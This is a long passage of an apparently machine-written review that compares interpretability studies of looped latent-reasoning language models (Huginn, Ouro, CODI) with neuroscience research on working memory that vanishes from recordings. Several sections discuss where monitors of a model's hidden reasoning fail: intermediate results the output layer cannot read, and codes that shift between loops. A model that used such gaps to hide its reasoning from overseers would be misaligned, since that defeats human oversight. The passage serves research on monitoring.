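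Aswal and colleagues also tried to predict each vector from the ones before it. For Coconut and CODI on arithmetic, copying the previous vector worked badly. A small neural network fitted to the task did best, and a linear map came close. So the changes partly follow a rule that holds across problems, and a monitor could in principle learn that rule and use it to translate between steps. But the rule would have to preserve the small part of the vector that encodes the 30, and a rule can predict the vector well overall without doing that.

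### Two lenses on Huginn

The first detailed look inside Huginn came from Lu and colleagues in July 2025. They ran the model for 16 loops, or 68 layers in all, and instructed it to answer sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 without writing any steps. It got 19% of them right. They read every layer with both the logit lens and the coda lens. If s is the state, W the output matrix and C the model's last two layers, the two readings are:

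logit lens: norm(s) W

coda lens: norm(C(norm(s))) W

The two lenses gave nearly opposite results. Under the logit lens, a large share of the five highest-ranked tokens were numbers after the first three core layers, but almost none were after the fourth. Under the coda lens, nearly all of them were numbers after the fourth layer, but almost none were after the first two. For one fourth-layer state, the logit lens listed "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens listed 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2.

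This pattern repeated in every loop. Huginn's format therefore changes from layer to layer within a loop and returns when the same layer runs again. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output has to work for both the next loop and the coda. The coda's failure on the other layers is partly to be expected, since it received only fourth-layer states in training.

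They then looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning. When computing 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should represent the 6 before the 7. They selected 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and that had different single digits as their intermediate and final results, then tracked the rank of both numbers across loops. To avoid layers where each lens works poorly, they used the logit lens only after the third layer and the coda lens only after the fourth.

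The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, and the final result mostly ranked higher from the start. The order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples, and Lu and colleagues didn't explain why. They found little evidence of a latent chain of thought but didn't rule one out.

Huginn may also have done little latent reasoning. On harder school problems it scored 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and more loops didn't help. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly Lu and colleagues marked the answers.

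### Lenses that transfer between loops

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested how far a lens carries across loops. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes in an earlier state affect a later one, averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂(later state) / ∂(earlier state)

If nudging the state at loop 5 in a direction tends to push the state at loop 6 towards the word "Italy", the lens maps that direction to "Italy". Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses, each with its own source and target, at many points in Huginn, using 1,000 passages of text.

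Lenses with the same distance between source and target were almost identical regardless of which loop they were fitted at, with a cosine of 0.9991, so a lens fitted at one loop could replace a lens fitted at another. This is the clearest direct evidence about transfer in a looped model, and it suggests that the code repeats from loop to loop.

Part of the agreement comes from using the same weights in every loop, which makes one loop's average effect on the next much the same wherever the states are similar. The result also applies to a lens for words in general text, not to a probe for an intermediate result in arithmetic.

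The lenses gave meaningful readings only when the target was no more than about two loops after the source, and edits to the state also worked only within about two loops. The contents, however, lasted through all 16 loops. Wang and Reid's interventions on the encoded question, which re-enters at every loop, indicate that Huginn keeps recomputing these contents from the question rather than holding them in a buffer. If so, a monitor could read the same content at each loop with the same short-range lens, but it couldn't use an early state to predict the contents of a much later one.

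Huginn's states also change less as the loops go on. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) followed the model's keys and values through up to 32 loops and found that they converge towards a fixed point, the values more slowly than the keys. A probe trained at loop 25 would probably work at loop 30 simply because little changes in between. This convergence loosely resembles the plateau in the monkeys' prefrontal code.

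Wang and Reid found a different arrangement in Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs all 48 of its layers four times. Ouro's training rewarded readable states at the end of every loop, and the output layer decodes the model's states best at those points. At the end of the third loop, the output layer's top token matched the model's final output up to 92% of the time.

The researchers used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" to follow the concept of Italy through the loops. The J-lens could carry the Italy signal from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, although they could detect Italy separately in both places. The signal carried into the third loop was only about a tenth as strong as the one already there, while the vector as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its magnitude. They attribute this to each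 loop converting its conclusions into a format close to words, which the next loop encodes again in a nonlinear way.

A probe trained in the second loop might still work in the third. The J-lens tracks how information travels from one state to the next, which can be nonlinear even if both states encode the concept the same way. Ouro runs the same layers in both loops, so the two codes may well be similar.

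### An answer without visible intermediate results

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes a looped model with 30 million parameters whose output layer never showed intermediate results. The model had learned 2,000 made-up facts about 200 entities and had to chain up to ten of them to answer a question. A two-fact question might ask for the employer of someone's sister, where the sister is the intermediate result.

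After each loop, Lam-Muir applied the output layer and checked the rank of the answer and each intermediate entity. By a criterion set in advance, the intermediate entities never appeared at any loop, for any chain length. The answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong entity typically went from negative to strongly positive in a single loop. Of these jumps, 96% were larger than nearly all the changes seen when the model came close to an answer without reaching it. Longer chains took more loops, with a median of one loop for one fact and four loops for ten facts.

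A trained probe might still have identified the sister. The output layer scores each token by the dot product of the state with that token's direction. A vocabulary for 200 entities and 10 relations may need only a few hundred directions, but the state has 768 dimensions, so the model could store the sister's identity in directions that don't affect any output score. A linear probe could then identify her every time, even though the output layer would rank her no higher than a random entity.

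Lam-Muir read the state only at the end of each loop, which may also have left few chances to detect an intermediate entity. A ten-fact chain has nine intermediate entities, but the answer arrived at loop 4, so only three earlier readings were available. The model must have combined several facts within some of its loops, and an entity that appeared and disappeared within one loop would not have been readable at the end of it.

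The study measured only output ranks and the movement of the state, so it shows that reading the state through the output layer fails, but other methods might still work. It also has a single author and covers only one model design and two training runs from the same random seed.

Even a trained probe can fail to find information that the model still holds. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether Ouro-1.4B still carried a digit from the question when it reached the last token of the prompt. The best check used ten copies of a question that differed only in that digit. Merin subtracted the average of the ten states from each state and trained a probe on what remained. The probe identified the digit in 92% to 97% of cases on questions not used in training, against 10% for guessing, so the state did carry the digit. Ordinary probes, which use one prompt at a time, identified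 it in only 15% to 23% of cases, and the best reached 36% with over 5,000 training questions. The digit changed the state only slightly, while differences in the rest of the question changed it much more. A monitor can't use the better method, because it would need ten versions of every prompt.

### Looped models in which probes find the steps

In a simpler setting, trained probes do find intermediate results, and the output layer often misses them. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) gave small looped models a shuffled list of links that join 16 nodes into a ring. A model had to follow the links from one node for a given number of hops and name the final node. Training did not reward it for representing the nodes in between.

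One study trained a separate linear probe for each hop after every layer. In a model with four layers and eight loops, the probes found the nodes in order, roughly one per loop. A model with only four loops covered several hops per loop. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the same task, the probes found no nodes for about 25 layers, then found all of them in quick succession.

The whole walk could be read from the output layer in only one training run for each number of loops. In that run of the eight-loop model, the output layer showed the current node and gave at most 10% of its probability to nodes the model had already passed, but the probes could still find those nodes for about two more loops. A monitor that used only the output layer would have concluded that the model had dropped them as soon as it moved on.

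Sesodia and colleagues also replaced the state partway through a walk with the state from a walk that began elsewhere on the same ring. In two of three runs, the model always finished the other walk if they made the swap after the second loop or later. So these models use the state that the probes read. But when the other state came from a different ring, only one of five runs combined the two walks as a step-by-step procedure would.

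Lu and colleagues may have missed a chain in Huginn because they used lenses and no trained probes. Training may also matter. Huginn's number of loops varied at random during training, and its training signal reached back through only the last eight, while the small models always ran the same number of loops. Even runs with the same design and training gave different results. One run with 16 loops reached the right answer by loop 10, but the probes never found hops 2 to 7, which they did find in other runs.

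Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, report something similar in models that feed back a vector, as Coconut does, but they did not test looped transformers. They trained their models from scratch on a harder version of ProsQA, without written reasoning steps. In the main setup, the model had to answer using only its six latent vectors, with no access to the question.

Those vectors followed a search outwards from the starting category. Cheng and Zhang showed this by comparing differences between problems in the vectors with differences in the sets of reachable categories. They then made pairs of problems with opposite answers by swapping two links at a chosen distance from the start, and moved one latent vector from one problem into the other. This transfer could change the answer from the early steps onwards if the swapped links were near the start, but only at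 later steps if they were farther away. A search that spreads step by step would produce this pattern. The result also weakens the worry that only training on written solutions produces an orderly latent code, at least for small models on an artificial task.

The evidence from larger looped models is weaker. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained classifiers on Huginn's states to predict whether its answer would be correct. With all 32 loops, the AUC was close to 1.0 on simple maths problems and about 0.8 on programming problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.758 for a similar probe on Ouro, compared with 0.515 for the model's own confidence in its next token. Trained classifiers can clearly get more from these states than the output layer does. But whether an answer is likely to be correct isn't an intermediate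 result, and a classifier can partly predict it by recognising hard questions.

Merin looked for an intermediate result in Ouro-1.4B, in problems that add or subtract two numbers and then use a third. The state just before the last digit of the answer contained a very small trace that matched a + b when the problem added and a − b when it subtracted. Merin couldn't distinguish this trace from the final answer with the third number added back. Replacing the trace changed the model's digit in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement.

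### Which studies tested transfer

Only two sources, Wang and Reid and the LessWrong post on CODI, directly tested whether a lens fitted at one step works at another. Wang and Reid's lenses were interchangeable between Huginn's loops. The post's lenses were not interchangeable between CODI's odd and even steps, but how the lenses learn, rather than a change in the code, could explain that.

The logit lens and the coda lens can partly show whether the code changes, because each applies the same decoding method at many steps. When the coda lens decodes numbers after the fourth layer of successive loops, or the logit lens decodes the same result at all six of CODI's steps, some part of the code must be stable. When a lens decodes nothing, the code may have changed, or it may never have been in a format that lens can decode.

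Liang and Pan, and Sesodia and colleagues, trained a new probe at each position and tested it only there, so their results can't show whether the code changes from step to step. Cheng and Zhang compared distances between vectors, which stay the same when a code rotates, so their comparison can't detect that kind of change.

On this evidence, Huginn has one format for each of its four core layers, so reading it would take four probes instead of 64, and CODI has either one format or two. Filling in the rest of CODI's matrix would take little work, because its six latent steps require only six probes and 36 tests. Liang and Pan's separate probes already identified the intermediate result with near certainty at every step, so a weak signal could not explain why a probe from one step failed at another.

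## Remembered items that disappear from brain recordings

A decoder trained at the right moment can still read a changing code. But for some remembered items, there is part of the delay when even a decoder trained and tested on the same moment does no better than guessing. The animal or person later uses the item correctly, so the brain must have kept it. Researchers have reported such gaps when a second task interrupts the delay and when attention moves to another remembered item. In monkeys, a trace of one trial can also disappear and then return during the next.

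### A second task or a second item

In *Neural mechanisms of dual-task interference and cognitive capacity limitation in prefrontal cortex* (2014), Watanabe and Funahashi recorded single prefrontal neurons while monkeys did two tasks at once. The monkeys had to remember a location during a delay, for an eye movement at the end of the trial. Until partway through the delay, they also had to attend to a particular place on the screen, and the difficulty of this second task varied. Each task interfered with the other, and the neurons became less able to represent task information.

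Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, uses these recordings as evidence against the textbook account. In Stokes's reading, the attention task effectively abolished the neurons' activity for the remembered location, even on trials when the monkey later looked at the right spot. The activity came back when the attention task ended. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, cite the same recordings for the opposite view, as an example of neurons that keep encoding an item outside attention. The same data can be used to support either view because it is hard to distinguish a large reduction in a signal from a complete loss without many cells and trials.

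A gap in recorded activity can occur without a distraction. Stokes also describes tasks with a fixed delay, in which strong activity sometimes appears only late in the delay, when the animal expects the test.

Human studies mostly use a second item instead of a second task. In *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Rose, LaRocque and colleagues, 2016), people saw two items from different categories (words, faces or directions of motion). A cue told them which item would be tested first. After that test, a second cue told them which item would be tested next, with either item equally likely. Between the first cue and the first test, people therefore attended to the cued item but had to remember the other in case they needed it later.

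Rose and colleagues trained classifiers on fMRI scans of people remembering a single item, then applied them to this task. The category absent from the trial served as a baseline. At first, the signals for both items were above this baseline. After the first cue, the cued item's signal stayed up and the uncued item's fell to baseline. If the second cue picked the previously uncued item, its signal rose again and the first item's fell. People answered these second tests accurately, so they had not forgotten the item. Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues had reported the same kind of drop with fMRI in 2012.

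LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014), in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory*, distinguish theories with separate stores for short-term and long-term memory from theories with a single store whose contents can be in different states. The drop fits the second kind of theory well, because the unattended item is still remembered, but in a different state from the attended one.

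### Bringing the item back with a magnetic pulse

In three further experiments, Rose and colleagues sent a single magnetic pulse through the skull during the delay. In the first, they recorded EEG and delivered the pulse 2 to 3 seconds after the first cue, when the unattended item's signal had fallen to baseline. The item's category then briefly became readable.

The evidence from this experiment was modest. It came from 2,952 trials over 18 sessions, with six people according to Barbosa and colleagues. The data were 3.6 times as likely if the pulse had an effect as if it had none. The item returned whether or not the pulse hit the brain region that responds most to its category, but the effect was larger and lasted longer when the pulse hit that region.

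The next experiment used different people and gave stronger evidence, with a ratio of 9.8. It also included a pulse after the second cue, when people knew they would not need the uncued item again. This pulse did not bring the item back, and the data were 3.4 times as likely if the pulse had no effect than if it had one. But by then the item had also been in memory longer, so the passage of time might have explained the difference. Fulvio and Postle (2020) separated time from need in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, and attributed an item's status to the person's control over memory.

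The classifiers identified only a category, so the pulse might have revived a general trace of "faces" rather than the particular face. In the last experiment, Rose and colleagues sometimes presented the unattended item as a wrong answer. After a pulse, people mistakenly accepted it more often, but only in the first test, when they still had to remember it. This suggests that the pulse affected the item itself.

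### A neutral flash

The magnetic pulse is one kind of perturbation test, which neuroscientists also call "pinging". Stokes compares the method to sonar, which uses the echo of a sound pulse to reveal the shape of a hidden object. A picture can serve the same purpose as the magnetic pulse. In the 2013 experiment by Stokes's group, an irrelevant picture shown during the delay produced a prefrontal response that depended on which cue the monkey had seen. But any recently seen picture could leave an after-effect on neurons, whether or not the monkey remembers it.

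In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) showed a flash to people who were remembering one striped patch. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the patch could be read from the EEG recordings throughout the delay, so the flash need not have revealed anything hidden.

*Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) added the missing control, an item that people had seen just as recently but no longer had to remember. Each trial of the first experiment, with 30 people, went as follows.

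1. Two striped patches appeared for a quarter of a second, one on the left and one on the right. People memorised the angle of both.
2. After 800 milliseconds, an arrow pointed to the patch that the test would ask about. People could forget the other one.
3. After another 900 milliseconds, three high-contrast bullseyes flashed for 100 milliseconds. They were the same on every trial and had nothing to do with the task.
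4. After a further 400 milliseconds, a test patch appeared, and people reported whether it was turned clockwise or anticlockwise from the remembered angle.

The flash was always the same, so the brain's response to it could depend on the remembered angle only if the brain's state already did. The researchers therefore tried to decode both angles from the response.

They used 17 electrodes at the back of the head. For each trial, they compared the voltage pattern with the average patterns of other trials, which they sorted into 12 groups by the difference in angle, θ. The decoding score was

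score = mean of [similarity(θ) × cos 2θ]

This average weights trials with the same angle by 1 and trials at right angles by −1. The score is therefore positive if similar angles produce similar patterns and about zero if the angle makes no difference.

The angle that people still needed was readable from 148 to 398 milliseconds after the flash, but the angle they could forget was not. Both patches had been on the screen at the same moment and for the same length of time, so the flash was not just revealing an after-effect of anything people had recently seen. People did better on the test in trials where the needed angle was easier to read, and worse in trials where the other angle was easier to read, perhaps because they had failed to discard it.

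In the second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patches because they were tested first on one and then on the other. The order stayed the same throughout a session, so they could attend to the patch tested first and keep the other for later. Before the flash, the attended angle remained readable to the end of the recording window, 1.2 seconds after the patches appeared. The unattended angle was readable from 82 to 542 milliseconds and then fell to chance. After the flash, both were readable, but the signal for the unattended angle was weaker and lasted only from 172 to 306 milliseconds.

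After a second flash, which followed the first test, the remaining item was readable, but decoding of the item already tested was not statistically significant. Wolff and colleagues concluded that brain activity tracks what a person is attending to, while a hidden state of the network, such as temporarily altered synapses, holds everything the person still needs to remember.

The flash did not seem to bring the original activity back. A decoder trained on the response to the patches could not read the response to the flash, or vice versa. In a separate experiment with 20 people, a flash just before the test did not make their answers more accurate. The flash may still affect memory under some conditions. *Phase-dependent amplification of working memory content and performance* reports that the effect depends on the phase of slow brain rhythms when the flash appears. At the phases where decoding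 worked best, people were more accurate with a flash than without one.

### The unattended item in alpha power

The case for silent storage depends on the unattended item being absent from the recordings just before the flash. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data and found the item in the ongoing electrical activity.

Their main analysis used alpha waves, which cycle 8 to 12 times a second. They filtered the EEG to this range, computed the power of the waves at each electrode, and ran the original decoder on power instead of voltage. The decoder could then read the angle of the unattended patch throughout the delay. Once the arrow had shown people which angle they could forget, the decoder could not read that angle.

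A remembered item may not show up in EEG voltage because the signal drifts slowly. Researchers correct for drift by subtracting the average voltage measured during a reference period, but this correction becomes less accurate over time. This problem may affect alpha power less. Barbosa and colleagues therefore suggest that unattended items have the same kind of active code as attended items, only weaker.

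They also looked for the item in the voltage itself. They smoothed the voltage before decoding it, averaged over the last 200 milliseconds before the flash, and pooled the trials from all sessions. Decoding of the unattended item fell just short of significance (p = 0.06, in a test that counted only positive scores). For the item that people could forget, p was 0.48.

Next they separated sessions with good recordings from those with poor ones by ranking them on how well the decoder worked early in the delay. They used half of the trials for the ranking and measured decoding in the other half, so that the selection would not create the result. In the better sessions, the unattended item was readable through the whole delay, including the last quarter of a second before the flash, but the discarded item was still unreadable. The unattended item's apparent return after the flash also occurred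 only in these sessions. If the flash revealed a silent trace, there is no obvious reason why it would do so only where an active trace was already readable.

### How a flash could help without silent storage

A flash can make a weak signal easier to read by reducing the noise around it, even if the memory itself doesn't change. Suppose a remembered "left" or "right" shifts the activity by only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. By the formula used earlier for the cross-temporal matrix, the best decoder is right Φ(0.2) = 57.9% of the time. If the noise falls by 30%, as in one simulation by Barbosa and colleagues, the decoder is right Φ(0.2/0.7) = 61.2% of the time. A researcher would then need about half as many trials to show that the decoder beats guessing, so an item that was slightly too weak to detect could become detectable.

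Sensory input is known to make neural responses less variable, and Barbosa and colleagues found that EEG voltage varied less from trial to trial after the flash. In the 2015 data, trials with better decoding also had less variability. They found no significant link between the two in the 2017 data, which matter most for the dispute.

The flash might also strengthen an active memory directly. In the textbook bump model, extra input to every neuron increases the advantage of those that are already most active, so the bump becomes more sharply tuned.

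Barbosa and colleagues simulated both the bump model and a model with silent storage. Extra input made activity vary less across trials in the bump model and more in the silent model, because a silent memory came back fully on some trials and not at all on others. The EEG responses to the flash also became less variable, as in the bump model. This evidence is indirect, because variability could fall in the whole brain's response while rising in the few cells that hold the memory.

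The most damaging finding concerns how Wolff and colleagues processed their data. From each response to the flash, they subtracted the average voltage of the 200 milliseconds before it. If the voltage already held a steady pattern for the item, this step removed it, so decoding had to start near zero whatever the brain was doing. When Barbosa and colleagues instead used a reference period at the start of the trial, the flash no longer produced a visible increase in decoding. Their simulations also showed that a late reference period can make a drop in noise look like a memory coming back.

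The magnetic pulse may work differently from the flash. It made the EEG more variable, as the silent model predicts, and changed people's answers, which the flash did not do on average. Barbosa and colleagues therefore think the pulse may reach a silent trace, though they add that small differences in the coil's position could have caused the extra variability.

Their reanalysis shows that the 2017 experiment is poor evidence for items stored without any activity. It doesn't rule out silent storage, because an active trace and a silent one can exist together, and the readable activity need not be what preserves the memory. That activity may depend more on how people use an item. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes recorded EEG from 50 people who switched between two remembered items (*A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, 2021). The item people had selected for their next decision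 was present in spontaneous activity during the delay, and this activity varied from moment to moment with how well they weighed the evidence.

### The colour experiment

One objection to the alpha result is that alpha power may track where people direct their attention rather than what they remember. The patches in the 2017 experiment were on the left and right, and people could have remembered an angle as a point on the edge of an imaginary circle. Barbosa and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that the voltage seems to carry the same content, and that an angle converted to a location would still be in an active code.

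Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024) tried to remove location from the task in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*. Their 30 participants saw two coloured discs, one after the other, in the centre of the screen. A number then showed which colour to remember, and 900 milliseconds later a white disc flashed. Participants answered on a randomly rotated colour wheel, so they couldn't prepare by remembering a position on it. Each person completed 1,536 trials.

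The table shows which items researchers could read in the two sets of data, after any cue that told people to drop one.

| Item | Voltage before the flash | Alpha power before the flash | Voltage after the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, unattended but still needed | Only in the reanalysis of the better sessions | Yes | Yes |
| Angle, no longer needed | No | No | No |
| Colour, still needed | No | Yes | Yes |
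| Colour, no longer needed | No | Briefly, then no | Yes |

The last row contains two new findings. First, an item that had disappeared from both voltage and alpha power became readable after the flash, as the original argument for silent storage required. Second, this item was the colour that people were allowed to forget, whereas the flash had revealed no trace of such an item in the 2017 experiment. The flash therefore can't reliably show which items a person is still keeping for later.

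People's answers were biased away from the unneeded colour. If they had simply confused the two colours, their answers would have been biased towards it. Kandemir and colleagues suggest that such items fade because memory stops refreshing them, and that their large number of trials may have helped them detect what was left. Colours might also leave stronger traces than the angles of striped patches.

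The voltage result before the flash is weak evidence of silence, because the decoder also missed the colour that people still needed. In this analysis, Kandemir and colleagues subtracted the average voltage within each 100-millisecond window, which removes any pattern that stays constant across the window. The alpha result is more informative, because the same method did find the needed colour in the same delay. But the method could have missed a weaker alpha signal for the other colour, and the researchers added the alpha analysis after seeing the data.

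The experiment also does not repeat the test that Barbosa and colleagues had challenged, which requires an item that people set aside but still need. Each colour here was needed either immediately or not at all. Barbosa and colleagues find a further sign of active storage in the later flash study by Wolff and colleagues in which responses drifted while the coding scheme stayed stable. They argue that an active memory should drift at random over a delay, while a silent trace should mainly decay.

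### In another region, another pattern or another signal

An item can also disappear from recordings of one brain area while another area still holds it. Christophel and colleagues reported in 2018, from a large sample of fMRI scans, that visual cortex held only attended items, while parietal and frontal areas held both attended and unattended ones. A researcher who looked only at visual cortex would have concluded that the unattended item was no longer in memory. The large sample also mattered, because the signals for unattended items are weak.

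The item may also stay in the same brain area but in a different pattern. Van Loon and colleagues found in 2018 that object-selective visual areas represent current and future goals in opposite patterns. In 2020, Wan and colleagues used EEG to track angles that people remembered during a 2-back task. Each angle took on an opposite format when people set it aside and returned to its original format when they needed it again.

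If the pattern reverses exactly, a decoder that tells "left" from "right" correctly 97.7% of the time on attended items will be correct only 2.3% of the time. Anyone who notices that the answers are consistently wrong can still read the item easily by flipping them. But a test that looks only for scores above chance will miss the item, and averaging normal and reversed items together can bring the score to 50%.

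This explanation fits some experiments better than others. Rose and colleagues trained their fMRI classifiers on single items that people were attending to, so the classifiers could have missed an unattended item whose pattern had turned by 90 degrees. A full reversal would probably have pushed the signal below the baseline, which did not happen. In their EEG experiments, they trained and tested on the same two-item task, which reduces the problem. Wolff and colleagues compared each trial's recording with recordings from the same moment in other trials where the same patch was unattended, so a changed pattern can't explain why they failed to read that patch.

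Sometimes the item is in a feature of the recording that the researcher didn't analyse. Mamashli, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Synchronization patterns reveal neuronal coding of working memory content*, recorded the magnetic fields of 20 people's brains while they remembered one of six artificial sounds. The researchers couldn't tell which sound it was from the power of the brain rhythms within each region. But they could identify it, throughout the period they analysed, from how rhythms in auditory cortex synchronised with those in frontal and parietal areas.

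The synchrony results show that ongoing activity carried information about the sound all along. Measurements of local power alone would have suggested silent storage, because the sound would have seemed to disappear and then return after a neutral burst of noise late in the delay. The burst made the sound easier to read from power in auditory cortex, but not in frontal or parietal areas.

Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of these difficulties. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021) describes neurons in people that respond to a particular concept, fall silent, and later become active again. Other neurons, including some with no preference for any picture, fired before these reactivations, much as a pulse or flash precedes them in the perturbation tests. But an electrode samples few cells. During the silent period, the item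 could have been held in synapses, in other brain areas, or in the timing of spikes relative to slow rhythms.

### A trace of the previous trial

Barbosa and colleagues argue that there is a better chance of finding silent storage with items that are no longer needed, because there is less reason to expect an active code for them. They point to their group's earlier work on the interval between trials. The group found no readable trace of the previous item during that interval, even in sessions with good decoding. Yet neurons that had helped store the item fired more in step with each other, and the item affected behaviour on the next trial.

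Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2026), in *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, report a gap of this kind within a trial. Two macaques saw a blue circle and a red square one after the other, each 8 to 48 millimetres from a central point, and had to choose the one that had been farther away. Although the distances in one trial were irrelevant to the next, the distance of the last shape in the previous trial biased the monkeys' choices by a few percentage points. They chose as if the distance of the first shape in the new trial had been closer to that earlier distance than it was.

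The researchers sorted the distances into near, medium and far, so chance accuracy was one third. Just before the first shape of a new trial appeared, they could decode the previous distance from prefrontal neurons. During the first half-second of the new shape, accuracy fell to chance. In the second half-second, it rose to nearly 60%, higher than before the gap. Decoders trained on activity from before the gap did not work after it, so the neurons were now encoding the distance differently.

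The previous distance still had an effect while it was unreadable. Benozzo and colleagues trained decoders for the current distance on trials with similar previous distances. The decoders did best on other trials whose previous distance was also similar, and got worse as the previous distances diverged. The effect was strongest in the first half-second, when the previous distance could not be decoded. Benozzo and colleagues suggest that a silent trace influenced how the neurons represented the new shape.

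By "silent" they mean that the neurons did not explicitly encode the previous distance. The neurons were still firing, and the history effect implies that this firing depended on the previous distance. The dependence may have been small compared with the effect of the current distance, or it may have taken a different form for each current distance, as in the XOR example. In either case, a linear decoder trained on all trials together could miss it. Training a separate decoder for each current distance would test this directly, but it would leave few trials for each decoder.

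The number of trials limits the evidence that the trace returns. When Benozzo and colleagues divided the trials by whether the previous shape and the new one had the same colour, neither half gave significant decoding of the previous distance, and the peak moved to the first half-second. They also combined neurons recorded mostly in separate sessions into one artificial population. The gap therefore appears in averages over many trials, and its timing on any single trial is unknown.

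## Storage outside current activity, in synapses and in model caches

If a remembered item really disappears from the brain's activity, something else has to hold it until it is needed. Synapses are the leading candidate, because their strength can stay altered for a second or more after a neuron fires. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks built a theory of working memory on this idea in 2008. In a transformer, the key-value cache can similarly hold information outside current activity.

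### A trace in the synapses

When an impulse reaches a synapse, calcium flows in and the synapse releases part of its supply of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal to the next neuron. This has two opposing effects on the synapse's response to the next impulse. The synapse has less neurotransmitter left to release (depression), but some of the calcium lingers, so it releases a larger share of what remains (facilitation).

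Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022), in *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, rebuilt the 2008 model and give its two equations. Here x is the fraction of the supply that is available, and u is the share of it that an impulse releases:

du/dt = (U − u)/τ_f + U(1 − u) × impulses

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − u x × impulses

The "impulses" term is zero except when the neuron fires. Each impulse raises u by U(1 − u) and uses up a fraction u of the supply. Between impulses, u falls back to its resting value U, and x recovers to 1. The effect on the next neuron is J × u × x, where J is the synapse's long-term strength.

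Facilitation decays with a time constant of τ_f = 1.5 seconds, and depression with a time constant of τ_d = 0.2 seconds. After t seconds without firing, a fraction e^(−t/τ_f) of the facilitation remains. After 1.5 seconds, 37% of the facilitation remains, but less than 0.1% of the depression does.

For example, with U = 0.2 and a neuron that has been firing steadily at 10 impulses per second, the equations give time-averaged values of u = 0.80 and x = 0.38. The table shows what happens after the neuron stops firing.

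| Time since firing stopped | Facilitation left | u | x | u × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 s | 88% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 s | 72% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 s | 37% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 3 s | 14% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 5 s | 4% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A rested synapse has a strength of u × x = 0.20. It is strongest a little under half a second after the firing ends, and after 1.5 seconds it is still about twice as strong as at rest.

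The network can store an item only if a group of neurons already represents it. Tiddia and colleagues simulated 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons included five groups of 800, with strong connections inside each group, as if from earlier learning. Giving one group extra input for 350 milliseconds made it fire and left its internal synapses facilitated. In the theory, the network can then keep the item after firing returns to normal. If the whole network later receives the same extra input, the facilitated group responds most strongly and suppresses the others through the inhibitory neurons. This is why a neutral flash or a magnetic pulse might reveal a silent item.

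However, with enough background input, the theory predicts that the group will start firing again by itself once its supply of neurotransmitter has recovered, because u is still high. The short burst renews the facilitation, and the cycle repeats. The simulated network could hold several items this way, with the groups firing one after another. A recording with enough neurons and good timing should be able to detect these bursts.

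Without any bursts, the item lasts only about as long as the facilitation. After 8 seconds, 0.5% of the facilitation would be left. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, a commentary from February 2026, discusses an extension by Mongillo and Tsodyks that adds augmentation, a slower strengthening of the same synapses. With a time constant of 20 seconds, 67% of the augmentation would remain after 8 seconds. According to the commentary, the extended model is conceptual and doesn't rest on specific recordings. It makes the testable prediction that disrupting augmentation should damage memory for the order and timing of items but spare the items themselves.

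Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026), in *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, simulated a more extreme case. In their network of 2,000 neurons, synapses stay active for five or seven time steps after a neuron fires. They activated 2% of the neurons once and let the network run. Activity eventually stopped completely. In some runs it then restarted without any input, and in others it never did. No neurons were active at the first silent step in any run, so even a perfect decoder of activity could not have distinguished the runs that would restart from those that would not.

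The synapses could predict whether activity would return, and a count of the excitatory neurons still able to pass on new activity predicted this almost perfectly. The model has no randomness after the first step, so only the synapses were left to determine the outcome. The more useful result is that one simple number was enough to predict it. But the synapses stored only whether activity would return, which is much less than a remembered colour or location.

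Synapses and firing might also hold different parts of a memory. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* (Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) presents a model of working memory in which firing represents how strongly an item is remembered, and fast changes in synapses represent how uncertain that memory is. When a cue indicated which of two colours mattered, the model's average error on that colour was 9.2 degrees, compared with 15.1 without a cue. The cue mainly reduced the uncertainty and had no significant effect on the strength, so in this model a recording of firing alone could miss most of what the cue changed.

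These results all come from simulations. Tiddia and colleagues note that experiments have found marked facilitation in prefrontal cortex. That doesn't show that the brain uses facilitation to remember, and networks can remember without it. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without short-term synaptic plasticity on an object memory task, and both kinds kept the object in memory despite distractors.

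### Storing an item and changing it

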